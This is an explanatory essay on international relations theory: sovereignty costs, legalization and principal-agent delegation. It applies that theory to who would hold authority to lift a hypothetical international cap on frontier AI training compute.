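# Sovereignty costs and why states keep security decisions away from international technical bodies

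## The decision at issue and the terms needed to discuss it

International technical bodies are organisations, or parts of organisations, through which governments employ scientists, engineers and inspectors to establish facts that matter to several countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical ones. Governments let such bodies inspect, measure and advise, but seldom let them make decisions that bind a state where security is at stake. Scholars of international relations and law have offered several explanations, including sovereignty costs, meaning the freedom to decide that a state gives up. The pattern would matter a good deal if governments had to decide whether a halted programme of advanced AI training may restart, which none has yet had to do.

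*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that forbids AI training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Suppose that the United States, China and most other states have agreed to this limit, and that some years later a panel of experts set up under the agreement reports that the limit can safely rise tenfold. If the report itself raises the limit, a company with its chips and code ready can begin a larger run the next morning. If the report is only advisory, governments must then meet and decide. The company may wait a month or may never be allowed to start, and one reluctant government may be enough to hold it up.

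### What would stop and what would restart

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step in that computation, such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues count any process that optimises the parameters as a training run, so the term covers later fine-tuning as well as the initial training. Frontier training is the training of the most capable models at the time, which has generally meant the largest runs.

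Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit would have prohibited training it.

A halt here means an agreement among states to forbid training above such a threshold and to check that everyone complies. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how this would work. Monitoring equipment on the chips would show whether anyone was using them for forbidden training. Inspectors would track chip production so that new chips went only to monitored data centres, and states would restrict research that made the threshold easier to get around. People could keep using existing models.

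The resumption decision is the decision to raise or remove the threshold so that frontier training may restart. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys the conditions under which states might relax or end a cap on training computation, and grades them against a set of criteria. But a list of conditions does not settle who declares that they have been met.

No such halt is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist, and what governments have agreed since then falls well short of a halt because it does not limit training. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that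 the same talks also produced an agreement to set up an AI safety channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the two presidents agreed in November that humans must stay involved in major military decisions.

The nearest thing to a pause is one company's voluntary delay. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November that the American developer Anthropic had put off training its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Because Anthropic imposed the pause on itself, the question of who may end it hardly arises, but that question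 would be the hard part of a pause among states that distrust one another.

### How binding, how precise, and who applies the rules

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary for comparing international agreements. It defines legalization as how far an agreement works like law and divides it into three dimensions.

- **Obligation**: a rule binds states legally, so that others may judge their conduct under the rules and procedures of international law.
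- **Precision**: the rules define unambiguously what they require, authorise or forbid.
- **Delegation**: states have handed third parties the job of carrying out the rules, saying what they mean in particular cases and settling disputes, and sometimes of adding new rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, and an agreement can be strong on one and weak on another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories deliberately made it non-binding and delegated little. Hard law is binding, and either it is already precise or a third party has the authority to make it precise. Soft law is weaker on at least one of the three dimensions.

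In arms control, states typically write precise, binding rules but keep the power to apply them. Abbott and colleagues code the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as high on obligation and precision and low on delegation. They describe the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water in much the same way, as binding and quite precise, with almost no legal authority delegated.

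A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would fit that profile well, but the condition for lifting it would not. The distinction Abbott and colleagues draw between rules and standards explains why. A rule, such as "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", settles in advance what counts as a breach. Under a standard, such as "Do not drive recklessly", somebody has to decide afterwards, from the facts of the case, whether the driver broke it. Countries can use standards at home because they have courts to apply them. There are few such institutions between states, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern therefore usually interpret it themselves.

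"No more than 10²⁴ operations" is a rule, like a speed limit, while "until training is safe" is much closer to "do not drive recklessly". If the drafters leave the second condition as it is and name nobody to apply it, each government will apply it for itself. They could try to turn it into a rule, such as by listing the tests that a safety method must pass, but they would have to know when they sign which tests will matter years later. Otherwise, they must delegate the judgment to someone they name.

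### Who decides, and what counts as deciding

Delegation here means that states conditionally grant authority to an independent body, which can then act without asking them each time. Pooling means that states decide jointly, under voting rules that can bind those who lose. The owners of a block of flats delegate when they hire a manager who may call a plumber without consulting them, and they pool when they vote on a new roof and the outvoted owners have to pay their share.

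Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored 72 organisations on delegation and pooling and found practically no correlation between the two (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, is in the top tenth for pooling because its member states decide by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 have very little authority of their own. In the Andean Community, a group of South American states, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member state to court, but the members have kept their vetoes over final decisions. A government that delegates risks the body pursuing its own agenda, while one that pools risks being outvoted.

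An expert body is an organ whose members are chosen for their technical competence and take no instructions from governments. The members of a political organ represent governments, as on the UN Security Council or the IAEA's Board of Governors. One organisation can have both kinds of organ. The OPCW, for example, has a Technical Secretariat and a Conference of member states that can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. We therefore cannot assume that inspectors decide anything at an organisation just because they work there.

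The distinction most relevant to the panel's report is between a finding and a decision. A finding states what is true, while a decision changes what someone may or must do. An engineer who reports that a bridge can carry 30 tonnes has made a finding. But if the posted limit is still 18 tonnes, the driver of a 25-tonne lorry may not cross until the highway authority decides to raise it.

Lawmakers can tie the decision to the finding, though. If the licensing office must issue a licence to everyone who passes the driving test, the examiner in effect decides who gets one. The drafters of a halt could do the same by having the threshold rise automatically once the panel finds that certain conditions are met. Governments would make the formal decision when they signed, but the panel would control whether it took effect.

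### Eight kinds of authority

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define delegation more broadly, as any case in which two or more states authorise an international body to decide or act. Their definition includes pooling and bodies that can only advise, so even a purely advisory panel on AI safety counts. People who disagree about whether states delegate on security may therefore agree on the facts but define delegation differently.

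More usefully, they divide such grants by what the body may do. The table lists their eight types and the examples they give, and the last column applies each type to a halt on training.

| Type of authority | What the body may do | Example | In a halt on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative | Create or amend treaties, issue binding directives | UN Security Council resolutions | Rewrite a threshold fixed in the treaty text |
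| Regulatory | Make rules that implement, interpret or fill gaps in existing obligations | Binding interpretations of trade agreements by three-fourths of WTO members | Adjust a threshold listed in a technical annex |
| Adjudicative | Decide a dispute, with or without binding force | International Court of Justice | Rule on whether a state broke the ban |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Collect reports, inspect, sometimes declare non-compliance or impose sanctions | IAEA, OPCW | Check how data centres use their chips |
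| Agenda-setting | Put proposals before those who decide, or keep them off the table | European Commission's sole right to initiate EU legislation | Propose a restart on which governments must then vote |
| Research and advice | Gather information, recommend | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Report that a higher limit would be safe |
| Policy implementation | Spend money and run programmes | World Bank | Fund shared safety research |
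| Redelegation | Pass authority on to another body | World Health Organization contracts with charities | Hire an outside laboratory to run tests |

A state can give an international body authority to monitor, advise, make rules or adjudicate without giving it the other powers. Some monitoring bodies may only collect and distribute information, while others may declare whether a state is complying. Bradley and Kelley describe research and advice as "by definition not binding", although the states that found a body can guarantee that its reports are heard in some forum.

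The answer to the company with its chips installed therefore depends on which kind of authority the panel holds, not on the quality of its science. If the panel has a mandate to advise, the limit stands until somebody else changes it. For the report to lift the limit by itself, the panel would need legislative or regulatory authority. Which of the two it would need could depend on where the drafters put the number. A change to the treaty text is an amendment, whereas Bradley and Kelley count changes to annexes and schedules as regulation. They concede that the boundary is uncertain, and it can matter domestically because a country's own law may require a particular procedure before the state takes on a new treaty commitment.

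They also count the power to authorise otherwise illegal conduct as legislative. Their example is the Security Council's power to permit the use of force. Permission to resume training has the same form. They note that legislative delegation is relatively rare.

A body without binding powers can still narrow a government's choices. When the UN Committee against Torture called on the United States in May 2006 to close the detention centre at Guantanamo Bay, it could not compel the closure, but its comment drew wide attention. Similarly, a government that wanted to continue the halt after a unanimous expert report in favour of restarting would have to explain why, as would one that wanted to restart against the experts' advice.

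An international body may also have less authority in practice than on paper. Bradley and Kelley measure the extent of a delegation by its legal effect and by the body's independence, which shrinks when states write a narrow mandate, supervise the body closely, control its funding or can leave at once. They warn that when states grant a body authority in a core area such as security, they may attach so much oversight that it has hardly any discretion.

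There are four competing explanations for how states handle these choices. The first is that governments keep security decisions because sovereignty costs are highest there. The second is that governments are reluctant to delegate because experts are difficult to control once appointed. The third is that rivals cannot let an outsider take a decision that might leave one of them stronger than the other. The fourth, which opposes the other three, is that states do bind themselves to independent experts when they need to, especially when nobody would otherwise believe their promises. The explanations differ on how much states have delegated on security, whether governments would classify a restart of frontier training as a security matter, and whether the design of an institution can reduce the drawbacks of delegating.

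## The view that security carries the highest sovereignty costs

The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal gave this explanation its standard form in 2000, in an article on why states choose hard law for some purposes and soft law for others. In their account, a government that wants other states to accept firmly binding obligations must usually accept the same obligations itself. It therefore weighs what it gains from the other states' promises against the freedom it loses by making its own.

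### What hard law offers and what it costs

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, bring together the benefits that Abbott and Snidal and like-minded scholars attribute to hard law. One benefit is credibility, because a government that breaks a binding promise faces legal sanctions or damage to its reputation, which gives other governments more reason to believe the promise. If the government had to pass a domestic law to carry out the treaty, people at home can also hold it to that law.

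Hard law also lowers transaction costs, the time and effort states spend dealing with each other. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) take their disagreements to standing committees and dispute panels, so they do not have to invent a procedure for each one.

The third gain concerns incomplete contracts, which are agreements that do not cover every situation. Suppose two companies each train half of a model, and each stays just below the limit of 10²⁴ operations. If the treaty does not mention split runs, someone has to decide whether the companies broke it. A hard agreement specifies who makes that decision.

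According to Abbott and Snidal, states tend to use hard law when they have much to gain from cooperating and much to lose if a partner cheats. A halt on frontier training would meet both conditions, since a state that trained in secret could get years ahead of those that kept their word. If governments looked only at the benefits, they would presumably want a very hard agreement, with a court or an agency to apply it.

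But hard law has drawbacks too. Governments bargain longer and harder over binding terms, which are difficult to change afterwards. Shaffer and Pollack report the view of socio-legal scholars that hard law works especially badly when it assumes fixed conditions but circumstances keep changing. A training threshold has this problem, because a limit of 10²⁴ operations would constrain developers less and less as they learned to get more out of the same computation. Abbott and Snidal, though, are most concerned with the loss of sovereignty.

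### Three grades of sovereignty cost

Abbott and Snidal use "sovereignty costs" for three losses of increasing severity: a worse outcome on a particular issue, the loss of authority over decisions in a whole field, and a more fundamental encroachment on the state's sovereignty.

A halt could involve all three. A government that wanted a limit of 10²⁵ and settled for 10²⁴ would accept a worse outcome on one issue. If it also let a panel set every later limit, it would give up authority over a field. And if the panel could make a ruling that left the country unable to defend itself, the government would hand over one of the functions a state exists to perform.

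Bradley and Kelley argue that sovereignty costs are highest when a delegation affects a state's territory or its relations with its own citizens. They say security delegations carry particularly high sovereignty costs because they concern the preservation of the state, and give the example of letting foreign or international officials command national troops. Delegations over international waters, the Arctic or outer space carry much lower sovereignty costs because states have fewer traditional powers to lose there.

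Delegation raises sovereignty costs more than a written rule does because a government can read a rule before it signs, whereas delegating means accepting decisions not yet made. Bradley and Kelley add that these costs grow with the legal force of the decisions and the independence of the body that makes them.

They use a treaty from the late 1960s to show how such a cost can grow. Under that treaty, the United States let the International Court of Justice settle disputes over the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. Most of the convention deals with matters between governments, such as the immunity of consuls, but one provision gives foreigners under arrest a right to certain kinds of notice. From the late 1990s the court relied on that provision in cases about foreign nationals facing the death penalty in the United States, and so reached into American criminal procedure. The United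 States eventually withdrew from the treaty that gave the court jurisdiction.

The same terms can also impose much higher sovereignty costs on one state than on another. Bradley and Kelley note that the Dominican Republic and Iran may in theory accept identical restrictions from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Dominican Republic gives up very little because it has neither the means nor the wish to build nuclear weapons. Most governments would likewise give up very little in a halt on frontier training, because they have no company able to start a large run. The sovereignty costs would fall mainly on the United States and China, and a halt would achieve little without them.

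The breadth of a resumption panel's mandate is a poor guide to its sovereignty costs, because a single ruling could shift the balance between great powers. Bradley and Kelley do expect narrow delegations to carry lower sovereignty costs than broad ones, other things being equal, and the panel's mandate is very narrow, since it decides only when to raise one number.

### Writing the difference in three letters

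Abbott and Snidal compare agreements using the letters O for obligation, P for precision and D for delegation. A capital letter stands for a high level, a small letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one. For delegation, a capital D means a body with independent administrative power or strong powers to adjudicate. A small d covers substantial information gathering, monitoring and non-binding arbitration. A dash can still include a consultative body in which governments bargain.

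The WTO's agreement on intellectual property is coded [O,P,D], for high obligation, precision and delegation. The 1963 test-ban treaty is coded [O,P,–], where the dash means low delegation. By Abbott and Snidal's definition, this makes the test ban partly soft law, even though it restrains nuclear powers.

The notation also helps describe the halt. If inspectors monitor data centres and a panel advises on safety, the agreement is [O,P,d]. If the panel's finding lifts the limit without a further vote, it is [O,P,D]. Governments could agree on the ban, the number and the inspections and still disagree over whether the panel should have that power.

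In security, both the gains from hard law and its sovereignty costs are high, so the theory must specify which part of an agreement states will weaken. Otherwise, it could fit almost any treaty. Abbott and Snidal's account suggests that states will hold back delegation. The US-Soviet arms treaties fit this account, but their pattern was well known by 2000, so testing the prediction requires a count across many treaties.

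### Soft law as a way to learn first

Abbott and Snidal expect states to choose softer agreements when sovereignty costs are high and when the facts are uncertain. Shaffer and Pollack list further conditions from Abbott and Snidal's later work, including a large number of parties, difficult ratification at home and uneven gains. States can soften an agreement by urging action rather than requiring it, or by adding exceptions and reservations.

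Abbott and Snidal draw on Daniel Ellsberg's idea of ambiguity aversion, in which people who do not know the odds they face judge a choice by the worst odds they consider possible. A government might believe that a future panel would side with it either seven times in ten or three times in ten, without knowing which. If it dislikes ambiguity, it will plan on three in ten. It may then prefer to leave the question of restarting open, even if writing a full answer into the treaty would take no time or effort.

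Soft law also lets governments see how an arrangement works before they commit further. They might begin with a non-binding threshold and a panel that only collects evidence, then harden the rules once they have seen how the panel behaves. But Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law is often the better choice in its own right, not just a step toward harder law.

The benefits of learning shrink when powerful states disagree about what they want. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states then use soft and hard rules against each other, bargain more strategically over soft rules, share less information and do less to persuade one another. Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about when to restart, each might treat a panel's draft safety criteria as an opening position in a negotiation.

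### Guzman and Meyer on why promises stay non-binding

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, define soft law more narrowly than Abbott and Snidal do, as non-binding rules or promises that still shape what states expect of one another. Under this definition, a binding arms treaty counts as hard law even if no agency applies it. Guzman and Meyer therefore explain why states leave a promise non-binding, while Abbott and Snidal also try to explain why states make binding promises without appointing anyone to apply them.

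The simplest of the four explanations is coordination. Sometimes states only need to agree on a common rule that each will then follow in its own interest, and a non-binding text lets them do so with less paperwork.

Their second explanation, loss avoidance, rests on the fact that punishment between states is wasteful. A fine moves money from one party to another, but a ruined reputation hurts the violator without helping the victim, and retaliation hurts both. Hard law deters more violations than soft law does, but it increases the parties' combined loss from each violation that still occurs. States choose soft law when this added loss outweighs the benefit of deterring more violations.

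In an invented example, hard law cuts the chance of a violation from 30 to 20 per cent but raises the joint loss from punishment from 10 units to 40. The expected loss from punishment then rises from 3 units to 8. Because hard law lowers the chance of a violation by 10 percentage points, it is worth those 5 extra units only if the violation itself would do more than 50 units of harm.

A secret training run could do enormous harm, so loss avoidance seems to favour a hard ban on training over a soft one, unless the hard ban would deter hardly anyone. A government convinced that one large run would put it permanently ahead might not care much about its reputation for keeping treaties.

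Guzman and Meyer's third explanation for soft law is that states may want to adjust rules later. A state may break a rule to exploit partners who still keep it, or it may break a rule that no longer works to push everyone towards a better one. Soft law reduces the consequences of both kinds of breach. It suits states that are unsure whether a rule will continue to make sense and are willing to let a leading state or group change it without a full renegotiation. Guzman and Meyer call this the delegation theory, although it does not require an independent body.

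This explanation fits a training threshold in one respect, because the right number will almost certainly change, but it fits badly in how other states would interpret a breach. If an American company began a run of 10²⁵ operations, the American government might say that the old limit was obsolete and invite others to follow. Chinese officials couldn't tell from the run itself whether the aim was to update the limit or to get ahead. Soft law works as a way of updating rules only if states can tolerate being exploited, and with frontier training they may not be able to.

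The fourth explanation is that when international courts and organisations interpret a binding rule, they change what everyone expects of the other states under that rule, even though the interpretation may not bind those states. Guzman and Meyer think governments sometimes set up such bodies to get around the need for every state's consent. An advisory panel on AI could gain influence this way if its definition of "safe" became the one that governments had to respond to.

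They also use an example from security to show how blurred the edge of soft law can be. President Carter signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but did not pursue ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration ruled out ratification in 1982 but promised to respect the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Both sides kept to the limits for several years. Each could stop as soon as it thought the other had stopped, and no outsider had a say in when the arrangement should end.

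### The 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

Governments recently put off deciding whether rules in a field close to AI should be legally binding. In November 2026 the parties to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that ended on 21 November. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference instead adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

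Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the convention's 128 parties would keep talking until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the outcome as having no firm commitment to rein in the weapons. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, reported that humanitarian groups had warned that military AI was moving far faster than diplomacy.

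States have agreed to work on rules without deciding whether the rules will bind them, so the level of obligation is still unsettled. At first sight, this is what Abbott and Snidal would expect, because the subject is weapons and the technology is changing quickly.

But most of the participating states wanted a binding treaty. They got a softer mandate because the convention works by consensus, which lets a single objector block what the others want. The result is therefore better evidence about the sovereignty costs facing the most reluctant government than about those facing governments in general. Some of the states that wanted a treaty may also have had little to give up, like the Dominican Republic with its nuclear restrictions. And because the dispute was about whether states would be legally bound, it is only weak evidence about whether they would let experts decide anything.

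### Consent and the right to leave

Hathaway (2007), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, offers the main objection to this view. She responds to American legal scholars, sometimes called the New Sovereigntists, who fear that international law shifts power from domestic lawmakers to distant institutions. She accepts that delegation and sovereignty can conflict, but argues that the conflict is much smaller than these critics suppose, because states consent to delegate.

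Hathaway's argument depends on treating sovereignty as a bundle of properties. One of these is independence, meaning that outsiders cannot put the state under a duty. A state that ratifies a treaty accepts the duty itself, so she concludes that delegation is often better described as a use of sovereign authority than as a loss of it, particularly when it lets states achieve things that none could achieve alone. A lasting halt on training would be one of those things, because if one government stopped on its own, others would continue.

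Hathaway also thinks that Abbott and Snidal define sovereignty costs too broadly. If a different outcome on one issue counts as a cost, then every international law that changes anyone's behaviour imposes one. Under the more widely accepted definition she cites, only reductions in a state's autonomy count, so agreements without delegation would hardly ever carry sovereignty costs. This removes the smallest of Abbott and Snidal's three grades of cost, but it does little to weaken their explanation of why states keep experts from deciding, because the remaining costs come mostly from delegation.

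States do use consent to limit delegation. The Genocide Convention lets any party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but Hathaway notes that many states refused that provision when they ratified, or insisted that no case go to the court without their express consent. This supports her claim that governments can control what they give away. It also supports Abbott and Snidal, because these governments accepted the ban on genocide but withheld delegation to the court.

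Consent is also limited because a government consents to a body, not to each of its later rulings. The United States agreed to the consular court procedure about thirty years before it learned what the procedure would mean for death-penalty cases. Critics of the sovereignty-cost view can answer that the United States then withdrew, and that a state free to leave loses its freedom only temporarily. How easy a treaty should make withdrawal is a matter of design, but their argument assumes that leaving restores what the state had before.

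Security may not carry the highest sovereignty costs. A July 2026 post on a US-led framework for semiconductor supply chains (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that an arrangement can become hard to leave even without a binding treaty. Members pay into a $250 million fund and send workers through a training scheme that the United States designed, while countries that stay outside risk seeming unreliable partners. Members can still leave, but each year inside makes it harder. If that is right, it is also a problem for Abbott and Snidal's account, because an arrangement can be legally soft and still reduce a government's freedom.

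### Can a government get its position back?

A panel with the power to lift the training limit might do so against the wishes of a government that considers the evidence weak. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a company in a rival country with 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips ready could then perform 10²⁵ operations in about a week, if its chips worked together as efficiently as those in a small cluster. If the treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal, the company could finish its training run long before the objecting government could leave the treaty.

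Leaving would not help much even if it took effect immediately. A government that objects because it fears an unsafe model cannot make the model safer by withdrawing, and it may lose access to the inspectors' reports. A government that fears falling behind can start training too, but the panel's ruling already allowed that, and the rival keeps its head start. The states could agree to restore the limit and delete the new model, but they would then have to check that nobody had kept a copy, and a model is a computer file that can be copied like any other.

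The reverse case is easier to repair. If the panel refuses to lift the limit and a government believes that training has become safe, the government can withdraw and let its companies start training. It cannot recover the benefits that better models would have brought in the meantime, but if everyone else obeyed the ban, it may have lost little ground to its rivals. Its withdrawal would probably end the halt for everyone, so the harm would fall largely on the states that wanted the halt to continue.

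Hathaway's case for consent with a right to leave is therefore much stronger for a panel that can prolong a halt than for one that can end it. A government might reasonably accept the first kind of panel and refuse the second. It would have less reason to accept even the first if it suspected a rival of training in secret, because every month the panel added to the halt would put the government further behind.

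## The view that governments cannot control the experts they appoint

A government might accept some loss of freedom and still refuse to let a panel restart training, because it doubts that the panel would use this power as intended. Political scientists analyse this worry with principal-agent theory, which comes from economics. A principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf and can take that authority back. In a halt on frontier training, the governments would be the principals and the panel their agent.

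*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) describes two ways agents disappoint their principals. Agents shirk when they put in as little effort as they can, and they slip when they shift policy away from what the principal wants and towards what they want themselves. A panel that met twice a year and reissued its last report would be shirking. A panel that accepted weak evidence of safety because its members wanted to see the next generation of models would be slipping. Both cause agency losses. Even a loyal panel would cause some, because choosing and supervising it takes effort.

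Hawkins and colleagues conclude that effective delegation is not inherently harder to design between states than within one, and they do not claim that control always fails. So if poor control explains why governments keep security decisions to themselves, something about those decisions must make the usual controls weaker or harder to use than elsewhere.

### Why governments appoint experts at all

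*Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam* (Pollack 1999) restates a model from Pollack's 1997 article on the European Union and gives four reasons for governments to delegate powers to an agent. An agent can monitor who is keeping an agreement, and it can fill the gaps in an incomplete contract. It can write rules that are too complex for governments to debate in detail, or that nobody would trust if an interested government wrote them. It can also control which proposals come to a vote, so that the losers of each vote cannot endlessly propose alternatives.

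A resumption panel would mainly serve the third purpose. Specialists might need months to judge whether a safety method works, and the Chinese government would be very unlikely to rely on an American finding that American companies could safely restart.

Pollack compared these reasons with the powers that governments granted in the main European treaties from 1957 to 1992. The reasons explain the tasks of the European Commission and the Court of Justice well, but they poorly explain the powers of the European Parliament, which governments expanded out of concern for democratic legitimacy. Founders may also want to secure a lasting advantage for themselves. *International Organizations and Regimes*, a set of study notes summarising Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of the permanent seats that the winners of the Second World War took on the UN Security Council.

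Bradley and Kelley's warning that close oversight can make a grant of authority meaningless also applies here. Hawkins and colleagues use "discretion" for a mandate that sets the goal but not the steps, and "autonomy" for the freedom that remains once the principal's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion because they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But Hawkins and colleagues argue that the inspectors had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. The example is not clear-cut, since in 2003 that pressure did not produce the report that Washington wanted.

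### Five means of control and what they cost

According to a summary of Kiewiet and McCubbins's *The Logic of Delegation*, a principal uses some controls before it delegates, such as selecting the agent, and others afterwards, such as demanding reports. Governments could control a panel on AI by screening its experts, requiring reports, setting its budget, having a second body check its work and recalling members.

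Screening means choosing experts whose views the government already knows and likes. In *Delegating to Enemies*, Gersen and Vermeule (2012) call the underlying assumption the ally principle: other things being equal, principals give more authority to agents who share their preferences. They add that history offers many exceptions, such as trustees, whom governments appoint to resist their instructions. Screening also shrinks the pool of candidates. Frontier AI is a small field, and a cautious government might have to pass over the people who know most about it because they have worked for companies that want to restart. Candidates can also hide their views, or change their minds once on the panel.

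Governments that rely on reporting can either inspect the panel's work routinely or wait for complaints. Pollack notes that routine inspection takes a lot of time and may still cover only a small part of what an agent does. Waiting for complaints takes less work, but during a halt they would come largely from companies with idle chips, which would object to every refusal. The panel could also shape its reports to suit itself. To detect this, a government would need specialists who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one, and with such specialists it would need the panel less.

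Governments have sometimes controlled the experts they appoint by cutting their budgets. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen 2012) describes how staff of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) planned an ambitious scheme against pollution in the Caribbean around 1980. The Reagan administration thought the staff were exceeding their role. Its budget office proposed ending the American contribution, which made up about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget. The United States settled for a smaller cut, but the staff lost much of their influence. The convention that the United States and 12 other countries signed in 1983 lacked the specific targets the staff had wanted.

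A similar threat failed a decade later. Donor governments wanted to merge the AIDS programmes of six international agencies and warned that they would stop paying unless the agencies cooperated. The agencies did not believe the threat, because any new body would need their medical knowledge and local contacts.

During a halt, cutting the panel's budget would mainly help governments that want the halt to continue. If the limit stays in place until the panel lifts it, these governments could delay a restart for years by depriving the panel of money for its tests, while a government that wants to restart would gain nothing from the cut.

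Governments can also give a second body the power to reject the panel's decisions. Van Gestel and Crombez (2014) modelled this arrangement for European trade policy and found that legislators may do best to appoint overseers with more extreme preferences than the members whose votes decide the outcome. Such overseers can credibly threaten to reject a proposal that the legislators would eventually accept. A cautious government might therefore want a review body even more cautious than itself. But that body might also block a restart the government wants, and governments would have two bodies to supervise instead of one.

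Recall is the most drastic control and is often slow. Pollack points out that principals must actively decide to punish an agent, so the agent can depart from their wishes as long as too few of them object strongly enough to act. All the member governments must agree to change the European Commission's mandate and then ratify the change at home. Pollack calls this the "nuclear option", effective but hard to use. Drafters of an AI agreement could make recall or a veto easier, but recall only changes who takes the next decision, and it could come too late to stop a week-long training run.

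Governments have nevertheless relied increasingly on supervision. Heldt and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack*, attribute this partly to governments' belief that some organisations had overstepped their mandates. But more control may not reduce drift. Jankauskas, Bayerlein and Knill, in *More Control*, point out that the usual view rests on two strong assumptions: that agents will slack unless controlled, and that control works.

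### When it pays to appoint an expert

Gehlbach's textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) uses a small model to show when a government should accept these problems. The trade-off is that an expert can fit policy to the facts better than the government can but may want something different.

Suppose a government must choose a training limit and does not know which one is right. Each doubling of the limit counts as one step, so 2 × 10²⁴ operations is one step above 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ is two. The loss is the square of the number of steps between the chosen limit and the right one, so a miss of four steps causes four times the loss of a miss of two.

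If the government decides alone, it picks its best guess. The right limit varies around that guess with variance s², so the government's expected loss, measured as the average squared miss, is s². A panel of experts knows the right limit but sets one b steps away from it, perhaps because its members care more about new medicines than the government does. The government's loss is then always b², so it should delegate when b² is less than s².

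With s² = 9 and b = 2, the government expects a loss of 9 if it decides alone and 4 if the panel decides, so it delegates. It does so even though it knows the panel will set a limit four times as high as it would like, or two doublings.

Now suppose the government is unsure how far the panel leans. Its estimate still averages 2, but with a variance of 6. The expected loss is the square of the average plus the variance, or 4 + 6 = 10, so the government refuses. For example, the panel might be equally likely to lean by 4.45 or by −0.45. These average 2, but their squares are about 19.8 and 0.2, which average 10. The government refuses because the small loss in the second case does not make up for the large loss in the first.

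Better information at home has the same effect. If the government's own agencies cut s² from 9 to 3, the government loses 3 by deciding alone and 4 by using a panel that is certain to lean by 2. It refuses the panel again, although the panel has not changed.

Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, prove related results about voters who delegate to a politician, using defence spending as an example. The voters do not know how great the external threat is or exactly what the politician wants. They should leave the politician a wider range of choices the less they know about the threat, and a narrower range the less they know about the politician's leanings. The proof covers only cases where voters are less certain about the threat than about the politician.

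In Laussel and Long's model, voters still delegate, but they set a minimum and a maximum and let the politician choose anything in between. Governments could similarly let a panel move the training limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, while deciding on any higher limit themselves. Doubt about a panel may therefore be a reason to restrict its power rather than give it none. This would not satisfy a government that thinks even the first increase could be dangerous.

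### Why high stakes do not explain refusal

In the model, higher stakes do not lead a government to keep security decisions for itself. If every mistake does three times as much harm, the expected loss from deciding alone rises from 9 to 27, and the loss from using the panel rises from 4 to 12. The government still delegates, and its gain from doing so rises from 5 to 15.

A fixed sovereignty cost matters less as the stakes rise, but a cost proportional to the stakes matters just as much as before. The table shows the government's expected loss with no sovereignty cost, with a fixed cost of 10, and with a cost of 6 that triples when the stakes triple.

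| | Deciding alone | Panel, no sovereignty cost | Panel, fixed cost of 10 | Panel, cost that grows with the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stakes | 9 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Stakes tripled | 27 | 12 | 22 | 30 |

With the fixed cost, the government refuses to delegate at ordinary stakes but delegates at high ones. If all sovereignty costs were fixed, states would hand over decisions about nuclear weapons more readily than decisions about postage. With the growing cost, the government refuses in both cases. Refusal becomes more common as the stakes rise only if the sovereignty cost rises faster than the stakes.

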